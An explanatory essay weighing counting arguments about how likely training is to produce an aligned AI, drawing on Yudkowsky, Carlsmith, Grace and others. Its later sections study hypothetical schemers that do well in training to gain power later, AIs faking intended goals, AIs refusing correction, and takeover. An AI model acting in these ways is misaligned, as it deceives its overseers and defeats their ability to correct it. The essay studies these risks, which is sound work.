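# How likely is an aligned policy? Base rates and the random-chance argument

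## What is meant by the chance of an aligned policy

AI alignment is the problem of getting an artificial intelligence to act as its designers, or people in general, would want. Some writers who expect this to fail argue that a trained system could behave in an enormous number of ways, only a tiny fraction of which humans would find acceptable, so training is unlikely to produce an acceptable one. Critics answer that training is nothing like picking at random, so the number of bad possibilities is weak evidence about what training will produce. The argument goes back to at least 2008. It drew fresh attention in September 2025, when Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which predicts human extinction if anyone builds a superintelligence with anything like current methods. Both sides talk about "the chance" that an AI turns out aligned, but they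 often mean the chances of different things.

### Policies, parameters and training

A policy is the rule that determines what a system does given what it observes. A chatbot observes texts and acts by replying, so its policy covers its reply to every possible text, including those nobody will ever type. No engineer writes this rule down; a neural network computes it from its parameters (or weights), the adjustable numbers that set how strongly each internal signal affects the next. Large language models have billions of parameters. Two different parameter settings can give exactly the same policy. For example, swapping two internal units together with all their connections leaves the outputs unchanged.

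Developers usually train such networks with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) or a close relative of it. They first choose a loss, a number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are on a set of examples. The algorithm takes a small random batch of examples, works out for each parameter whether a slightly higher or lower value would reduce the loss, and moves every parameter a little in the helpful direction. In symbols:

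θ_new = θ_old − η ∇L(θ_old)

Here θ is the list of all parameters, L is the loss on the batch, ∇L is the list of the loss's slopes, one for each parameter, and η is the step size. Training repeats this step many times. The starting values and the choice of batches are random, but the direction of each step follows from the examples.

The loss depends only on what the network does on those examples. *IABIED Book Review*, an online review of the 2025 book, illustrates this with the video game CoinRun. In 2022 researchers rewarded an AI for collecting a coin that was always at the end of the level. "Go to the coin" and "go to the end of the level" earned the same reward, so training could not distinguish between them. When the researchers put the coin in random places, the AI still ran to the end of the level and rarely got the coin.

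### Three populations and one formula

In this debate, a chance is a share of some population of possibilities. Defining that share requires a measure, which is a rule that gives each set of possibilities a weight. One measure counts every item once, and another uses volume in parameter space. A base rate is the share of acceptable policies in a stated population, weighted by a stated measure.

The measure is easy to leave out. Nora Belrose, a machine-learning researcher who rejects counting arguments, has fairly asked people to stop calling mind-space "enormously broad" until they can name a measure on it that isn't arbitrary. *The Universe of Minds* (Yampolskiy, 2014) treats every mind as a piece of software and concludes that there are infinitely many. The items on an infinite list can't all have the same positive weight if the weights must add up to one. Anyone who quotes a share of "all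 possible minds" has therefore given some minds more weight than others, or cut the list off somewhere.

The population matters as much as the measure. At least three are in play:

- **All parameter settings.** Every combination of values that a network's parameters could take, nearly all of which compute nothing useful.
- **The training-fit set, T.** All policies that score well in training, whatever they do elsewhere. Both CoinRun policies belong to it.
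- **The policies that real training runs produce.** A team starts from particular random values, with particular data and a particular version of SGD, and gets one model; other runs give others.

The acceptable set, A, contains all policies that would count as aligned under a stated standard. The standard needs to be stated because people set very different ones. Yudkowsky sets a very low standard in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He would accept a powerful system that completes one decisive engineering task with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

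With μ for the measure, the share of A within the training-fit set is

P(A | T) = μ(A ∩ T) / μ(T)

where A ∩ T contains the policies that are both acceptable and good in training, and μ(T) is greater than zero. If one starts from weights on parameter settings, the weight of a policy is the total weight of all the settings that produce it.

Suppose a toy network has 1,048,576 possible parameter settings of equal weight, and 1,024 of them score well in training. If 512 of those 1,024 are also acceptable, P(A | T) is one half, and the settings that are both acceptable and well trained make up 1 in 2,048 of the whole. If only one is acceptable, P(A | T) is 1 in 1,024, and that setting makes up 1 in 1,048,576 of the whole. Both fractions of the whole are tiny, so a tiny fraction doesn't show whether a well-trained network is likely to be acceptable. P(A | T) also doesn't determine what a real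 training run will produce, because SGD may not draw evenly from the 1,024. In the first case, for example, it might only ever reach fifty of them, and those fifty might all be acceptable or all be bad.

### Bits

Such shares soon become too small to write out easily, so people in this debate often express them in bits. A probability p is −log₂ p bits, so a chance of 1 in 2^k is k bits, and each additional bit halves the chance. One coin landing heads is 1 bit, ten heads in a row is 10 bits (1 in 1,024), and a one-in-a-million chance is about 20 bits.

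The scale is handy because successive conditions add up. If μ gives the whole space a weight of one, then

−log₂ μ(A ∩ T) = −log₂ μ(T) − log₂ P(A | T)

In the toy network, a random draw has about a 1 in 1,000 chance (10 bits) of landing in T. If it does, the chance that it is acceptable is either about 1 in 2 (1 bit) or about 1 in 1,000 (10 bits).

Bits also measure the length of a description, and the two uses are easy to confuse. There are 2^1,000,000 strings of a million bits, so a uniform random draw has a 1 in 2^1,000,000 chance of picking any particular one. But 2^999,990 of these strings begin with ten zeros, so the chance of picking one of those is 1 in 1,024, the same as it would be if the strings were fifty bits long. The size of the space limits how improbable a property can be, but the actual improbability depends on how much of the description the property fixes, which the size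 of the space doesn't determine.

### From the space of possible minds to the 2025 book

The idea of a space of minds predates the argument about alignment. Yampolskiy begins his survey with Aaron Sloman's 1984 paper "The Structure of the Space of Possible Minds". Yudkowsky used the idea in a 2008 essay, *The Design Space of Minds-In-General*, mainly to warn against generalising about minds. His diagram shows humanity as a tiny dot in a far larger region. He wrote that, if we consider all the minds that a trillion bits can specify, a claim that every mind does something has two to the trillionth power chances to be false, while a claim that at least one mind does it has as many chances to be true. SE Gyges's *Counting Arguments and AI* (2026) collects this passage and later ones like it to argue against them, but concedes that the 2008 essay does not quite assert that anyone will draw a mind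 at random.

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom named the underlying idea the orthogonality thesis, which holds that an agent's intelligence places almost no limit, in principle, on what it ultimately wants. A year later Yudkowsky restated the thesis, basing it on the huge range of possible mind designs. He added that a superintelligence with a "randomly generated utility function" (a utility function scores outcomes by how much an agent wants them) would do nothing worthwhile with the galaxy, because it would be unlikely to want, by chance, a diverse civilisation of beings with interesting lives.

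Arbital, a site that explained alignment concepts, later repeated the 2008 passage in its entry *Orthogonality Thesis*, with a million bits in place of a trillion. The entry admits that the argument is "exceptionally generic" and would work equally well for any property of a mind. As Gyges notes, Yudkowsky's 2022 list gives the LessWrong version of the entry as a prerequisite and refers to "unbounded degrees of freedom" in what an AI might come to want.

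The bluntest wording comes from the 2025 book, in which Yudkowsky and Soares write that a mature AI will end up with intricate preferences that nobody could realistically foresee, and that these are "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own, no matter how it was trained". Gyges and *IABIED Book Review* quote the sentence identically, and the phrase does not appear in the passages from 2008, 2013 and 2022 that Gyges quotes. Shortening it to "vanishingly unlikely to be aligned" omits that the sentence is about the preferences a mature AI ends up with, and that it applies however the AI was trained. The full sentence is a claim about the policies that real training runs produce.

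Gyges instead reads "vanishingly unlikely" as a term of art in probability theory for a chance so low that one may treat it as zero. On this reading, the phrase makes sense only for someone who is comparing the sizes of two spaces and imagining a draw. This argument seems weak. Mathematicians do speak of vanishing probabilities, but the phrase is also everyday English for "extremely unlikely", and a person can think a project extremely unlikely to succeed for ordinary engineering reasons.

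### Whether these authors argue from a random draw

Gyges's wider case doesn't depend on that phrase. Gyges compares the argument for doom with creationist arguments about biology. Creationists count the possible states of something, such as the amino acids in a protein, argue that only a vanishingly small fraction of those states function, and conclude that nothing could find a functioning one by chance. They give odds such as one in 10^77 or one in 10^150 (about 256 and 498 bits).

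The biological argument fails for two reasons. First, although mutation is random, selection systematically discards failures and keeps what works in every generation, so an improbable result doesn't have to arise in a single step. Second, things that work tend to resemble other things that work. The proteins with which humans perceive red and green are about 96% similar, so a green one is fairly easy to reach from a red one, though very unlikely to arise from scratch. Gyges finds the same mistake in a 2024 paper by Iris van Rooij and colleagues, who claimed to have proved that learning human-like intelligence from data is intractable, and who illustrated this with the roughly 10^270 situations that a fifteen-minute conversation could contain. Their reasoning wrongly implies that a phone's autocorrect should do no better than chance.

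Gyges raises the choice of measure in a footnote about AIXI, Marcus Hutter's mathematical ideal of a perfect (and uncomputable) reasoner, which Yudkowsky's 2008 essay mentions. AIXI weights its hypotheses by simplicity. A program n bits long gets a weight of 2^(−n), so the short programs carry nearly all the weight however many long ones there are. Gyges takes this as a rebuttal of Yudkowsky based on a formalism that Yudkowsky himself cites. It does show that a vast space can be manageable to search. But AIXI's weights apply to hypotheses about the world, not to minds, and a short program could be as unfriendly as a long one.

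Defenders say that Gyges misunderstands the argument from the size of the space, which is meant to show only that unfriendly minds are possible. The Arbital entry defines orthogonality as a claim that "there exists at least one possible agent" of a given kind, and adds that the space of designs contains nice AIs as well as AIs that only want paperclips. The claim is meant to rebut the view that any sufficiently intelligent machine would become kind. *Orthogonality*, on the companion website to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, likewise says that the thesis implies nothing about how easy it is to create an AI with one objective or another, and that any given method of growing AIs will make some preferences easier to instil than others.

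Critics see this as a retreat. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* calls it a motte and bailey, in which someone makes a bold claim (the bailey) and, when challenged, falls back on a modest one that is easy to defend (the motte). The modest claim here is that intelligence and bad motives can in theory go together, and the bold one is that we should expect almost no relationship between the two, so alignment is extremely unlikely. Gyges accuses Yudkowsky of the same thing.

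The texts partly support each side. The 2013 sentence about a randomly generated utility function, which Gyges treats as nearly conclusive, describes what such an AI would do. It does not assert that training generates goals at random, though mentioning the case may suggest that something like it was expected. The later writings fit the charge less well. In MIRI's 2022 list, Yudkowsky says that he means difficulty "in practice, using the techniques we actually have", which would be an odd qualification for someone reasoning about a random draw from all possible minds. The book's website also has a separate premise, which may be false, about gradient descent itself: the only preferences it makes disproportionately easy to instil are complex, weird and unintended ones.

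Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, also reads the book this way, and neither the argument he reconstructs nor his response to it depends on drawing a policy at random. In his reconstruction, contemporary machine learning gives an AI strange drives that happened to produce well-rewarded behaviour in training, and those drives lead to catastrophe once the AI is more powerful or meets unfamiliar situations. Carlsmith takes this worry seriously but is less pessimistic than the book, partly because an AI that reliably refuses to go rogue could be safe even with quite alien motives.

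*IABIED Book Review*, which on balance leans slightly towards the book, still uses a counting argument. The reviewer asks how the book's authors can be so confident about something they call unpredictable, and answers with a lottery: a player can be sure of losing without knowing the winning number, because the prior chance of winning is so low. The review also compares a randomly selected goal to shuffled metal parts that fail to assemble into a Boeing 747, an image Gyges calls the most memorable creationist one. The reviewer then adds a second premise, that present training methods aim badly, so a miss is likely because the target is small and the aim is poor. This seems the fairest reconstruction of the argument. The size of the target determines the odds only to the extent that the aim is poor, so the argument depends on a claim about training that counting possible goals cannot support.

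### Competence is equally improbable under a random draw

One can check the crudest version of the argument, in which training is a random draw, even if a different version was intended. Gyges points out that a very large, untrained neural network with random parameters is a real example of such a draw. The odds that it does anything useful are astronomically low, and it outputs nothing or white noise.

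A random draw would therefore be about as certain to miss competent networks as aligned ones. Yet training routinely produces competent networks, such as chatbots that hold conversations and image classifiers that recognise cats. The rarity of a property among all parameter settings therefore does not imply that it is rare after training, and this holds for alignment too.

Untrained networks pose another problem for the crude argument, because the base rate of acceptable parameter settings depends on what "acceptable" means. Almost every random setting produces noise, which is harmless but useless. The base rate is therefore near one if "acceptable" means only "causes no catastrophe" and near zero if it means "does what its users want". Neither figure bears on networks that can write software or run a laboratory.

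In terms of bits, SGD has already supplied the −log₂ μ(T) that a random draw would have needed as luck, because the loss measures how well a network does in training and each step reduces it. What remains is −log₂ P(A | T), corrected for any bias SGD has toward some policies in T over others. Training's success at producing competence doesn't show that this remainder is small. In evolution, the improbable outcome is survival, which is also what selection rewards, so the creationist argument fails. In machine learning the reward is for doing well in training, and an acceptable and an unacceptable policy can do equally well there, as the two CoinRun policies did. Gyges's comparison therefore refutes the claim that training could not find a rare kind of policy, but it needs a further premise to refute the claim that training doesn't select for acceptable policies.

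Gyges argues that the targets of training come from human data and human concerns, and that it would be hard to make anything reasonably intelligent without teaching it a great deal about human values. Carlsmith argues more cautiously that current models must grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness early in their development, which makes those concepts more likely to structure their motives, although a system can understand a value without being motivated by it. Gyges doesn't claim that AI is inherently safe either, and accepts that incautious developers could cause a disaster.

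The open questions are then what share of competent, well-trained policies is acceptable and how far actual training departs from that share. Even the share is undefined until someone specifies which policies belong in A. Carlsmith has elsewhere set out his own counting argument about competent, well-trained policies.

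## How large the set of acceptable policies is

"Aligned" can mean that an AI wants exactly what humanity would want, or only that it never causes a disaster. Far more policies meet the second definition than the first.

### Three standards

The strictest standard in common use is an exact match with ideal human values, meaning the values people would hold after as much reflection as they liked. Yudkowsky calls an AI that meets this standard a "Sovereign". People could safely let a Sovereign direct the whole future, and it would not let anyone stop it. Carlsmith describes it as an AI that people would happily make dictator of the universe, and argues that alignment research should aim at something else.

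Carlsmith would aim for something closer to obedience: the AI reliably follows instructions and accepts correction, even when people want to shut it down or change its values. Its own values may be odd or incomplete, so long as it turns down chances to act against the people in charge. He thinks this leaves more room for error because it depends on the AI refusing certain actions and doesn't require it to have a correct picture of a good future. The refusals also need to hold only on inputs the AI actually receives. He compares this to image classifiers, which can be reliable enough to use even though they misclassify doctored pictures that would not fool a person.

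*Giving AIs safe motivations* divides the work into two steps. Developers first get the AI to follow instructions on safe inputs, which give it no opportunity to go rogue, and then try to ensure that it also follows them on dangerous inputs. The paper argues that the second step becomes much easier if the AI isn't faking good behaviour, though something new about the dangerous inputs could still cause it to stop following instructions.

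One loose standard is that the AI never causes a catastrophe. A lazy or frequently mistaken AI can meet it, and so can one with unintended goals, as long as it doesn't pursue them in ways that harm humanity. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* argues that unintended motivations may well take few resources to satisfy. For example, if an AI wants a grader to give its work a high score, its developers can arrange that with very little effort. Yudkowsky's minimum standard in *AGI Ruin* is even looser because it tolerates a large risk of catastrophe.

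The set of acceptable policies probably grows as the standard loosens, but the larger sets don't fully contain the smaller ones. A Sovereign would refuse correction, so it fails the obedience standard. A perfectly obedient AI could cause a catastrophe if someone told it to, which may be why Carlsmith writes of following instructions "in safe ways".

A policy contains a response to every possible situation, and the standards differ in how many of those responses they constrain. An exact match constrains the response wherever something of value is at stake, while the no-catastrophe standard constrains it only where the AI could cause a catastrophe. As with the million-bit strings that begin with ten zeros, the chance of meeting a standard depends on how much the standard fixes, not on the policy's total length. Loosening the standard can therefore raise the share of acceptable policies by an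 enormous factor.

### Why a small error might ruin everything

The best-known argument that the target is tiny comes from Yudkowsky's essay *Value is Fragile*, published in January 2009. He claims that the future will contain "almost nothing of worth" unless it is shaped by a goal system that inherits human morals reliably and in detail. He would welcome even a galaxy of strange beings whose pleasures and projects he could never understand, but he thinks we get such a future only if that inheritance succeeds. If it fails, he expects something pointless, such as a universe covered in paperclips.

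He supports this with minds that have almost all of human value but lack one component:

- A mind without boredom finds a single excellent experience and replays it until the end of time.
- A mind that values the right feelings, but doesn't care whether they correspond to anything, goes around feeling that it has made a discovery or helped a friend without doing either.
- A mind that values everything except conscious experience makes real discoveries, with nobody there to enjoy them. Yudkowsky admits that he doesn't know whether this one is possible.

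He says that more than one such loss would destroy all value, though not every one would. He also anticipates the reply that any intelligent being would come to dislike repetition, because trying new things is useful. An agent that maximises some quantity has a reason to explore, but only until it has a good enough idea of what works best. After that, most such agents would repeat the best option they had found. On his account, wanting novelty for its own sake is a peculiarity that evolution gave humans.

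In another essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, Yudkowsky lists sympathy, boredom and consciousness as the human qualities that matter most, and says that losing any one of them would lose most of the future's expected value. But he adds that if an alien species had evolved just these few, "we might even want to be friends". He calls making such a list a fool's errand because human nature is so complicated. Even so, the list suggests that a handful of features may account for most of the value, and a target with a few critical features is much larger than one in which every detail has to be right.

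These examples fall short of a general argument that small errors are fatal. In *An even deeper atheism*, Carlsmith writes that the closest thing to a formal argument he has seen is "extremal Goodhart". Under Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people aim at it. In the extremal version, an AI maximises V, a slightly wrong copy of what people really value, U. Among the options that people normally consider, U and V are correlated. A powerful optimiser searches a much larger space, including arrangements of matter that nobody has thought about, and there the correlation may break down. If it breaks down completely, an outcome's V is no evidence about its U, so one should expect the outcome with the highest possible V to be about as valuable as a random arrangement of matter. Carlsmith says this argument is far from airtight and that someone would need to explain when and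 why the correlation breaks down.

### Leaving something out and getting it slightly wrong

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, objects that Yudkowsky's examples involve the wrong kind of error, because each sets one component of value to zero. Somebody writing down human values from memory might make that error, but the examples are little evidence about the smaller errors to expect from a system that learned from a lot of data. She says one could equally call human faces fragile, because a face without a nose no longer looks like a face. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but systems trained on photographs almost never do. Nearly all the artificial faces on a website she looked at were normal, though one, on another occasion, was neon green goo.

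Grace uses d for the distance between an AI's goals and the human goals it was trained to have. Proving that d won't be exactly zero doesn't justify pessimism, because d only has to be small enough, and nobody knows how small that is. Grace has trouble describing a slightly wrong set of values that training might plausibly produce and that would be an absolute disaster. She asks whether it would be an AI with a slightly different concept of justice, or one that cared a little too much about satisfaction relative to joy. The philosopher William MacAskill has also objected to reasoning from a narrow target.

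Jenner and Treutlein (2022), in *Response to Katja Grace's AI x-risk counterarguments*, agree that some small errors are harmless, and one can prove it. Suppose that U and V never differ by more than ε in any state of the world. Let a be the state that the AI chooses because it has the highest V, and b the state that is really best. Then

U(a) ≥ V(a) − ε ≥ V(b) − ε ≥ U(b) − 2ε

The outer steps hold because U and V never differ by more than ε, and the middle step holds because the AI prefers a to b. The AI's choice is therefore at most 2ε worse than the best state, however hard it optimises.

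However, the error has to be small in every state. Jenner and Treutlein worry about an AI whose goals are nearly perfect in simple situations that people understand well, but much less accurate elsewhere. The average error could then be tiny. But if V is far too high in even one reachable state, that state may have the highest V, and the AI would then choose it. Training on more examples of ordinary situations would do little to help.

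The same problem affects the comparison with faces. A face generator produces typical faces and doesn't search for the image with the highest possible "faceness" score. When researchers search for the image that most strongly activates part of a trained image classifier, with no other restrictions, they tend to get noise and odd repeating patterns. Grace's face example is therefore good evidence about systems that imitate typical human behaviour, but weaker evidence about systems that search for the most extreme outcome their learned values would endorse.

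She also says d would be large if an AI understood that it was in training and pretended to have the intended goals, because its real goals could then be almost anything. Her optimism depends on avoiding this.

### How extreme the optimisation must be

*Value fragility and AI takeover* (Carlsmith, 2024) construes value fragility as the claim that slightly different value systems tend to lead in importantly different directions under extreme optimisation. Carlsmith thinks the optimisation does need to be somewhat extreme when the values are similar, though he regards how extreme as an open question. An AI with slightly odd concepts of helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty might behave very much like an AI with the right ones until it searched hard enough to find cases where the concepts diverge. Mild optimisation seems to be enough when the values are very different from human ones. Even a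 mild effort to make paperclips, for example, produces little that humans value.

People usually expect extreme optimisation because a superintelligence would be very good at getting whatever it wants. Carlsmith replies that this assumes a lot about what it wants. A paperclip maximiser values each extra unit of resources as much as the last and cares about the indefinite future. An AI could instead get 99% of the value available to it from a small amount of resources and need whole galaxies only for the remaining 1%. It could also care about completing today's task, or about how it acts as well as what results. A small literature covers designs for powerful systems that don't optimise very hard, and if any of those designs works, high intelligence doesn't imply extreme optimisation. However, anyone who wants an outcome has some reason to want more of it, and Carlsmith asks, half in jest,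 whether "less optimised" is just another word for "worse".

Carlsmith has not yet found a strong argument that fragility would matter less in a world with many powerful AIs than in a world with one, though some people hope it would. If the AIs divided the universe and each filled its part with a different kind of office supply, a human would be no happier than if a single AI had filled it all with paperclips.

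Fragility also concerns what an AI would do with the world after taking control, and doesn't by itself give the AI a reason to take control. Carlsmith notes that if takeover were very easy, even an AI that would get 99% of what it wanted from a human-run world might take over for the last 1%. If takeover were difficult, fragility could still matter, because an AI with slightly different values might see a human-run future as nearly worthless and so accept a larger risk to prevent it. Fragility is therefore a strong reason to think the acceptable set is small under the exact-match standard, but under the no-catastrophe standard one also needs reasons to expect the AI to try to take control and succeed.

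In his later essay on the 2025 book, Carlsmith accepts the fragility claim for AIs that pursue long-term outcomes extremely hard with values that are not quite right, but he denies that developers need to build such AIs. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that an AI that accepts correction is the better near-term aim, but they expect this to fail too, because taking control would help an AI pursue almost any goal. Carlsmith concedes that an AI that refuses certain actions could look for the nearest strategy that its refusals don't cover. They disagree about whether training can produce dependable refusals, and the size of the exact-match target doesn't settle that.

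### Whose values form the target

The argument for fragility, as stated, applies to any difference in values, including differences between people. Carlsmith has friends who think that a universe of blissful experiences inside simulations would be excellent, while Yudkowsky gives it as an example of a future whose value has been destroyed. If Carlsmith's friends would still think so on reflection, then by this argument they are in effect paperclip maximisers relative to him. The same might be true of two utilitarians with slightly different ideas of the best kind of pleasure. Taken far enough, the argument implies that people can't trust anyone else with the future, or even themselves after a change of mind.

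Carlsmith doesn't accept that conclusion, and thinks that plenty of humans would bring about something far better than paperclips. Someone who trusts human values but not an AI's then needs a further premise about how similar humans are. One candidate is that people's values would converge if they reflected for long enough. Carlsmith's best guess is that the values of slightly different versions of one person often would. Convergence is separate from fragility, because many starting points could lead to the same final values even if a small difference in the final values were disastrous. If they do, a wide range of starting points is acceptable even if the final values must match exactly.

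Grace uses the differences between people to argue that "human values" is a region rather than a point. If an AI's values fall within the range that humans hold on reflection, a future under that AI is no worse in expectation than one under some other human. One person's reflection could also lead to different values, depending on accidents in the process. She also describes a larger region, which contains the values that incentives can keep in line. Human society already depends on such incentives, since most people with very bad values behave tolerably because it is in their interest. She expects this larger region to be smaller for AIs more capable than humans, since an AI that behaves well only while somebody can punish it may stop once nobody can.

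Matthew Barnett, an AI researcher, goes further and argues that no single meaning of "human values" makes the usual narrow-target argument work. He reconstructs the argument in four premises: there is something called human values, humans broadly share it, it would be catastrophic if AIs lacked it, and it is an extremely narrow target. He then considers three possible meanings of the phrase.

"Human values" could mean the aims that individuals pursue, such as money, status and happiness for themselves and their families. People don't share these aims, since each person mainly wants these things for a different set of people. Almost everyone alive a hundred years ago is now dead, so on this reading the passage of time has already replaced nearly all human values. Barnett concludes that human values in this sense depend on which individuals happen to be alive, rather than being shared across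 the species.

It could mean the rules by which people get along, such as those against murder and theft. Humans share these and losing them would be terrible, but Barnett doubts they are a narrow target, since many alien civilisations with different tastes might arrive at them. Or it could mean cultural values, such as languages and customs. These may be hard to reproduce exactly, but Barnett sees no reason to call a change in them a catastrophe unless it also damaged laws and institutions.

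Critics reply that an AI could have rules against murder and still not count humans among those the rules protect. Humans have never applied "do not murder" to animals, and the perpetrators of many atrocities began by denying that their victims were people. Barnett answers that AIs will learn from human data and work inside human institutions, which already treat humans as legal persons. He also points out that plenty of humans care about animals, while hardly anyone cares about maximising paperclips. He claims only that the target isn't extremely narrow, and accepts that an AI could still miss it.

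Barnett's argument works well against people who shift between these meanings, but less well against Yudkowsky, who uses a fourth, namely what people would value on reflection, including the standards by which they revise their values. In this sense, the target may well be narrow and missing it may be very bad. The most doubtful assumption is then that humans share the target, as Carlsmith's friends illustrate. People with different aims can also share an interest in staying alive to pursue them. That shared interest is enough to make an AI that kills everyone a catastrophe for all of them, but it supports only the loosest standard, because an AI can avoid killing everyone without matching anyone's ideal values.

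When Barnett calls a rule against theft natural, he is weighting possible rules by how likely a civilisation is to arrive at them. The rule could be common among civilisations but rare among all possible rules.

### A worked example with forty dispositions

Suppose 40 yes/no dispositions fully describe an AI's conduct, such as whether it admits mistakes and whether it lets people switch it off. There are 2^40 configurations, about 1.1 trillion, which we treat as equally likely for now.

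If only one configuration is acceptable, its share is 2^(−40), about 9 in 10^13. Even if a million are acceptable, their share is only about 9 in 10^7, which is less than one in a million, because there are about 1.1 trillion configurations in total.

Now suppose that only 5 of the 40 dispositions matter, and the AI is acceptable with or without the other 35. Then 1 in 32 configurations is acceptable, or about 34 billion. Nobody could list them all, but one line is enough to describe them. Yudkowsky's short list of critical qualities would define a set like this if the list were complete.

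A standard can instead tolerate a few errors anywhere. With up to 4 errors in 40, the number of acceptable configurations is

1 + 40 + 780 + 9,880 + 91,390 = 102,091

where the terms count the ways to make zero, one, two, three and four errors. Their share under equal weights is about 9 in 10^8. An AI that gets 90% of its dispositions right is therefore very unusual among all possible configurations, because most of them get about half right.

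Equal weights amount to tossing a fair coin for each disposition, and training presumably does better than that. If training gets each disposition right with probability 0.95, independently of the others, the chance of getting all 40 right is 0.95^40, about 13%, and the chance of making no more than 4 errors is about 95%.

| What counts as acceptable | Acceptable configurations | Share under equal weights | Chance if training gets each right with probability 0.95 |
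|---|---|---|---|
| All 40 right | 1 | about 9 in 10^13 | about 13% |
| Up to 4 errors anywhere | 102,091 | about 9 in 10^8 | about 95% |
| 5 critical dispositions right | about 34 billion | 1 in 32 | about 77% |

If all configurations are equally likely, an AI has about a one in eleven million chance of meeting the tolerant standard of at most 4 errors in 40 dispositions. If training gives each disposition a 0.95 chance of being right, the AI is nearly certain to meet it, although the set of acceptable configurations is the same. The weights also change which standard is easier to meet. Under equal weights, an AI is hundreds of thousands of times more likely to get 5 critical dispositions right than to meet the tolerant standard, but with training at 0.95 it is more likely to meet the tolerant standard.

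The weights can also make a large acceptable set less likely. Suppose that a million configurations are acceptable, but each differs from the training target in 20 places. Their combined chance is about 9 in 10^7 under equal weights but only about 3 in 10^21 under the 0.95 weighting, because training almost never produces configurations that far from its target.

The result depends heavily on the assumed figure of 0.95. At 0.9, the chance of no more than 4 errors drops to about 63%, and at 0.8 it drops to about 8%. That is still far higher than the chance under equal weights, but few people would be comfortable with an 8% chance of an acceptable AI.

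### When dispositions go right or wrong together

The dispositions are probably not independent, since one cause can affect many of them. In the extreme case, training gets all 40 right with probability 0.95 and otherwise gets all 40 wrong. Each disposition still has a 95% chance of being right, and the average number of errors is still two. But the chance that all 40 are right rises from 13% to 95%, and the chance that all 40 are wrong rises from about 1 in 10^52 to 1 in 20.

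This kind of correlation between dispositions makes a policy more likely to meet a strict standard, but can make it less likely to meet a loose one. If the standard allows 10 errors, a policy would fail it about 3 times in a million with independent dispositions and 1 time in 20 with perfectly correlated ones. Someone who cares only about avoiding the worst outcomes should therefore be less reassured by a high average when dispositions are correlated.

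A milder version gives similar results. Suppose that 90% of training runs produce an AI that gets each disposition right with probability 0.99, and the other 10% produce one that does so with probability 0.59. The average probability is again 0.95. The chance of a perfect result rises from 13% under independence to about 60%, but the chance of no more than 4 errors falls from 95% to 90%, because the bad runs average about 16 errors each. Deceptive AI, which Grace sets aside, would be one cause of such runs, since an AI that was only pretending to have the right dispositions could have many of them wrong at once.

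Which dispositions are wrong also matters. Suppose that training always gets 35 dispositions right, and that the other 5 concern situations that never come up in training, so each is as likely to be wrong as right. The average success rate is about 94%, and the chance of no more than 4 errors is 31 in 32. But if those 5 are the critical ones, the chance that the AI is acceptable is only 1 in 32. Jenner and Treutlein have this worry about goals that are accurate only in simple cases, and a good average over all 40 dispositions would hide the problem.

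### Reliability over repeated use

So far a disposition has been either right or wrong, but an AI may behave well nearly every time and fail occasionally. People also use the same model many times over. If each use has an independent chance p of a failure, the chance of getting through n uses without one is

(1 − p)^n ≈ e^(−pn)

If a policy fails on average once per million uses, it has about a 37% chance of getting through a million uses without failure, and less than a 1 in 20,000 chance of getting through ten million. To have a 99% chance of getting through a million uses, its failure rate must be about one in a hundred million.

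How worrying this is depends on the standard. An AI that ignores an instruction once in a million uses may be acceptable if somebody notices and corrects it, but even one catastrophic failure is too many. A low rate of catastrophic failure per use can also make an AI sound more reliable than it is, because most uses of a chatbot give it no opportunity to cause a catastrophe. If only one use in a thousand did, one catastrophic failure per million uses would mean that the AI failed in one of every thousand opportunities.

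An average failure rate, even an accurately measured one, is not enough to say how likely a long run without failure is. That also depends on whether failures are independent or share a cause, such as a kind of input that makes every copy of the model fail at once. For example, the same average of one failure per million uses could come from a model that has a one-in-a-million chance of always failing and otherwise never fails. Such a model would almost certainly get through a million uses without failing.

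## The counting argument about policies that do well in training

An AI could pass a very long run of tests by behaving well only until it has a chance to do otherwise. In his 2023 report *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith uses the term "schemer" for such a model, which does well in training in order to gain power later for its own goals. He gives a counting argument for expecting training to produce a schemer. The argument counts only the models that do well in training (the training-fit set T), not all possible minds.

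### Four kinds of well-trained model

Carlsmith's example is a model that gets a reward for collecting gold coins during an episode, which is the stretch of activity that training scores. Four kinds of model would score well:

- A training saint wants gold coins in the episode, which is exactly what training rewards.
- A misgeneralised model wants something that nearly always goes with getting coins, and pursues it without any thought of training. The CoinRun AI that ran to the end of the level is a simple case.
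- A reward-seeker wants the reward itself.
- A schemer wants something beyond the episode, such as paperclips for all time, and collects coins because a good score protects its chance of getting them.

The argument then has four steps:

1. To do well in training, a non-schemer needs a fairly specific goal. It must want coins, something that closely tracks coins, or the reward.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal. Wanting paperclips, staples or happiness for all time would each give it the same reason to do well in training.
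3. So there are, in some sense, more schemers than non-schemers that do well in training.
4. So, other things being equal, we should expect SGD to select a schemer.

Carlsmith acknowledges that step 2 assumes scheming would work. If good scores didn't protect a model's goals from further training, a model that wanted paperclips would have no reason to collect coins. He also says that "more" is a loose word here, because comparing possible goals requires a measure.

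He mentions a related argument by Mark Xu, which counts objectives instead of kinds of model. A powerful model will pursue many things as means and few for their own sake. So probably most models that pursue a given objective pursue it as a means to something else. If so, a model that collects coins probably collects them for some further purpose.

Neither argument gives the share of acceptable policies, because non-schemers aren't necessarily aligned. If no schemer is acceptable, then

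P(A | T) = P(non-schemer | T) × P(A | non-schemer, T)

Suppose 10% of the training-fit set are schemers and half of the rest are acceptable. Then P(A | T) is 45%. Removing every schemer would raise it only to 50%, because half of the non-schemers would still have unacceptable goals that they don't try to hide.

### Car parts and gradient steps

Carlsmith uses an example from Ben Garfinkel to warn against a mistake: most arrangements of car parts aren't a car, so building a car must be very difficult. The conclusion is false because people who build cars don't arrange the parts at random. Gyges criticizes creationists for the same mistake. Carlsmith thinks the simplest worry about alignment, that aligned goals are a narrow target, needs a further claim about why training won't be selective enough to hit that target. Counting schemers is an attempt to supply that claim. Its premises are that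 training will find a model in T and that most models in T are schemers.

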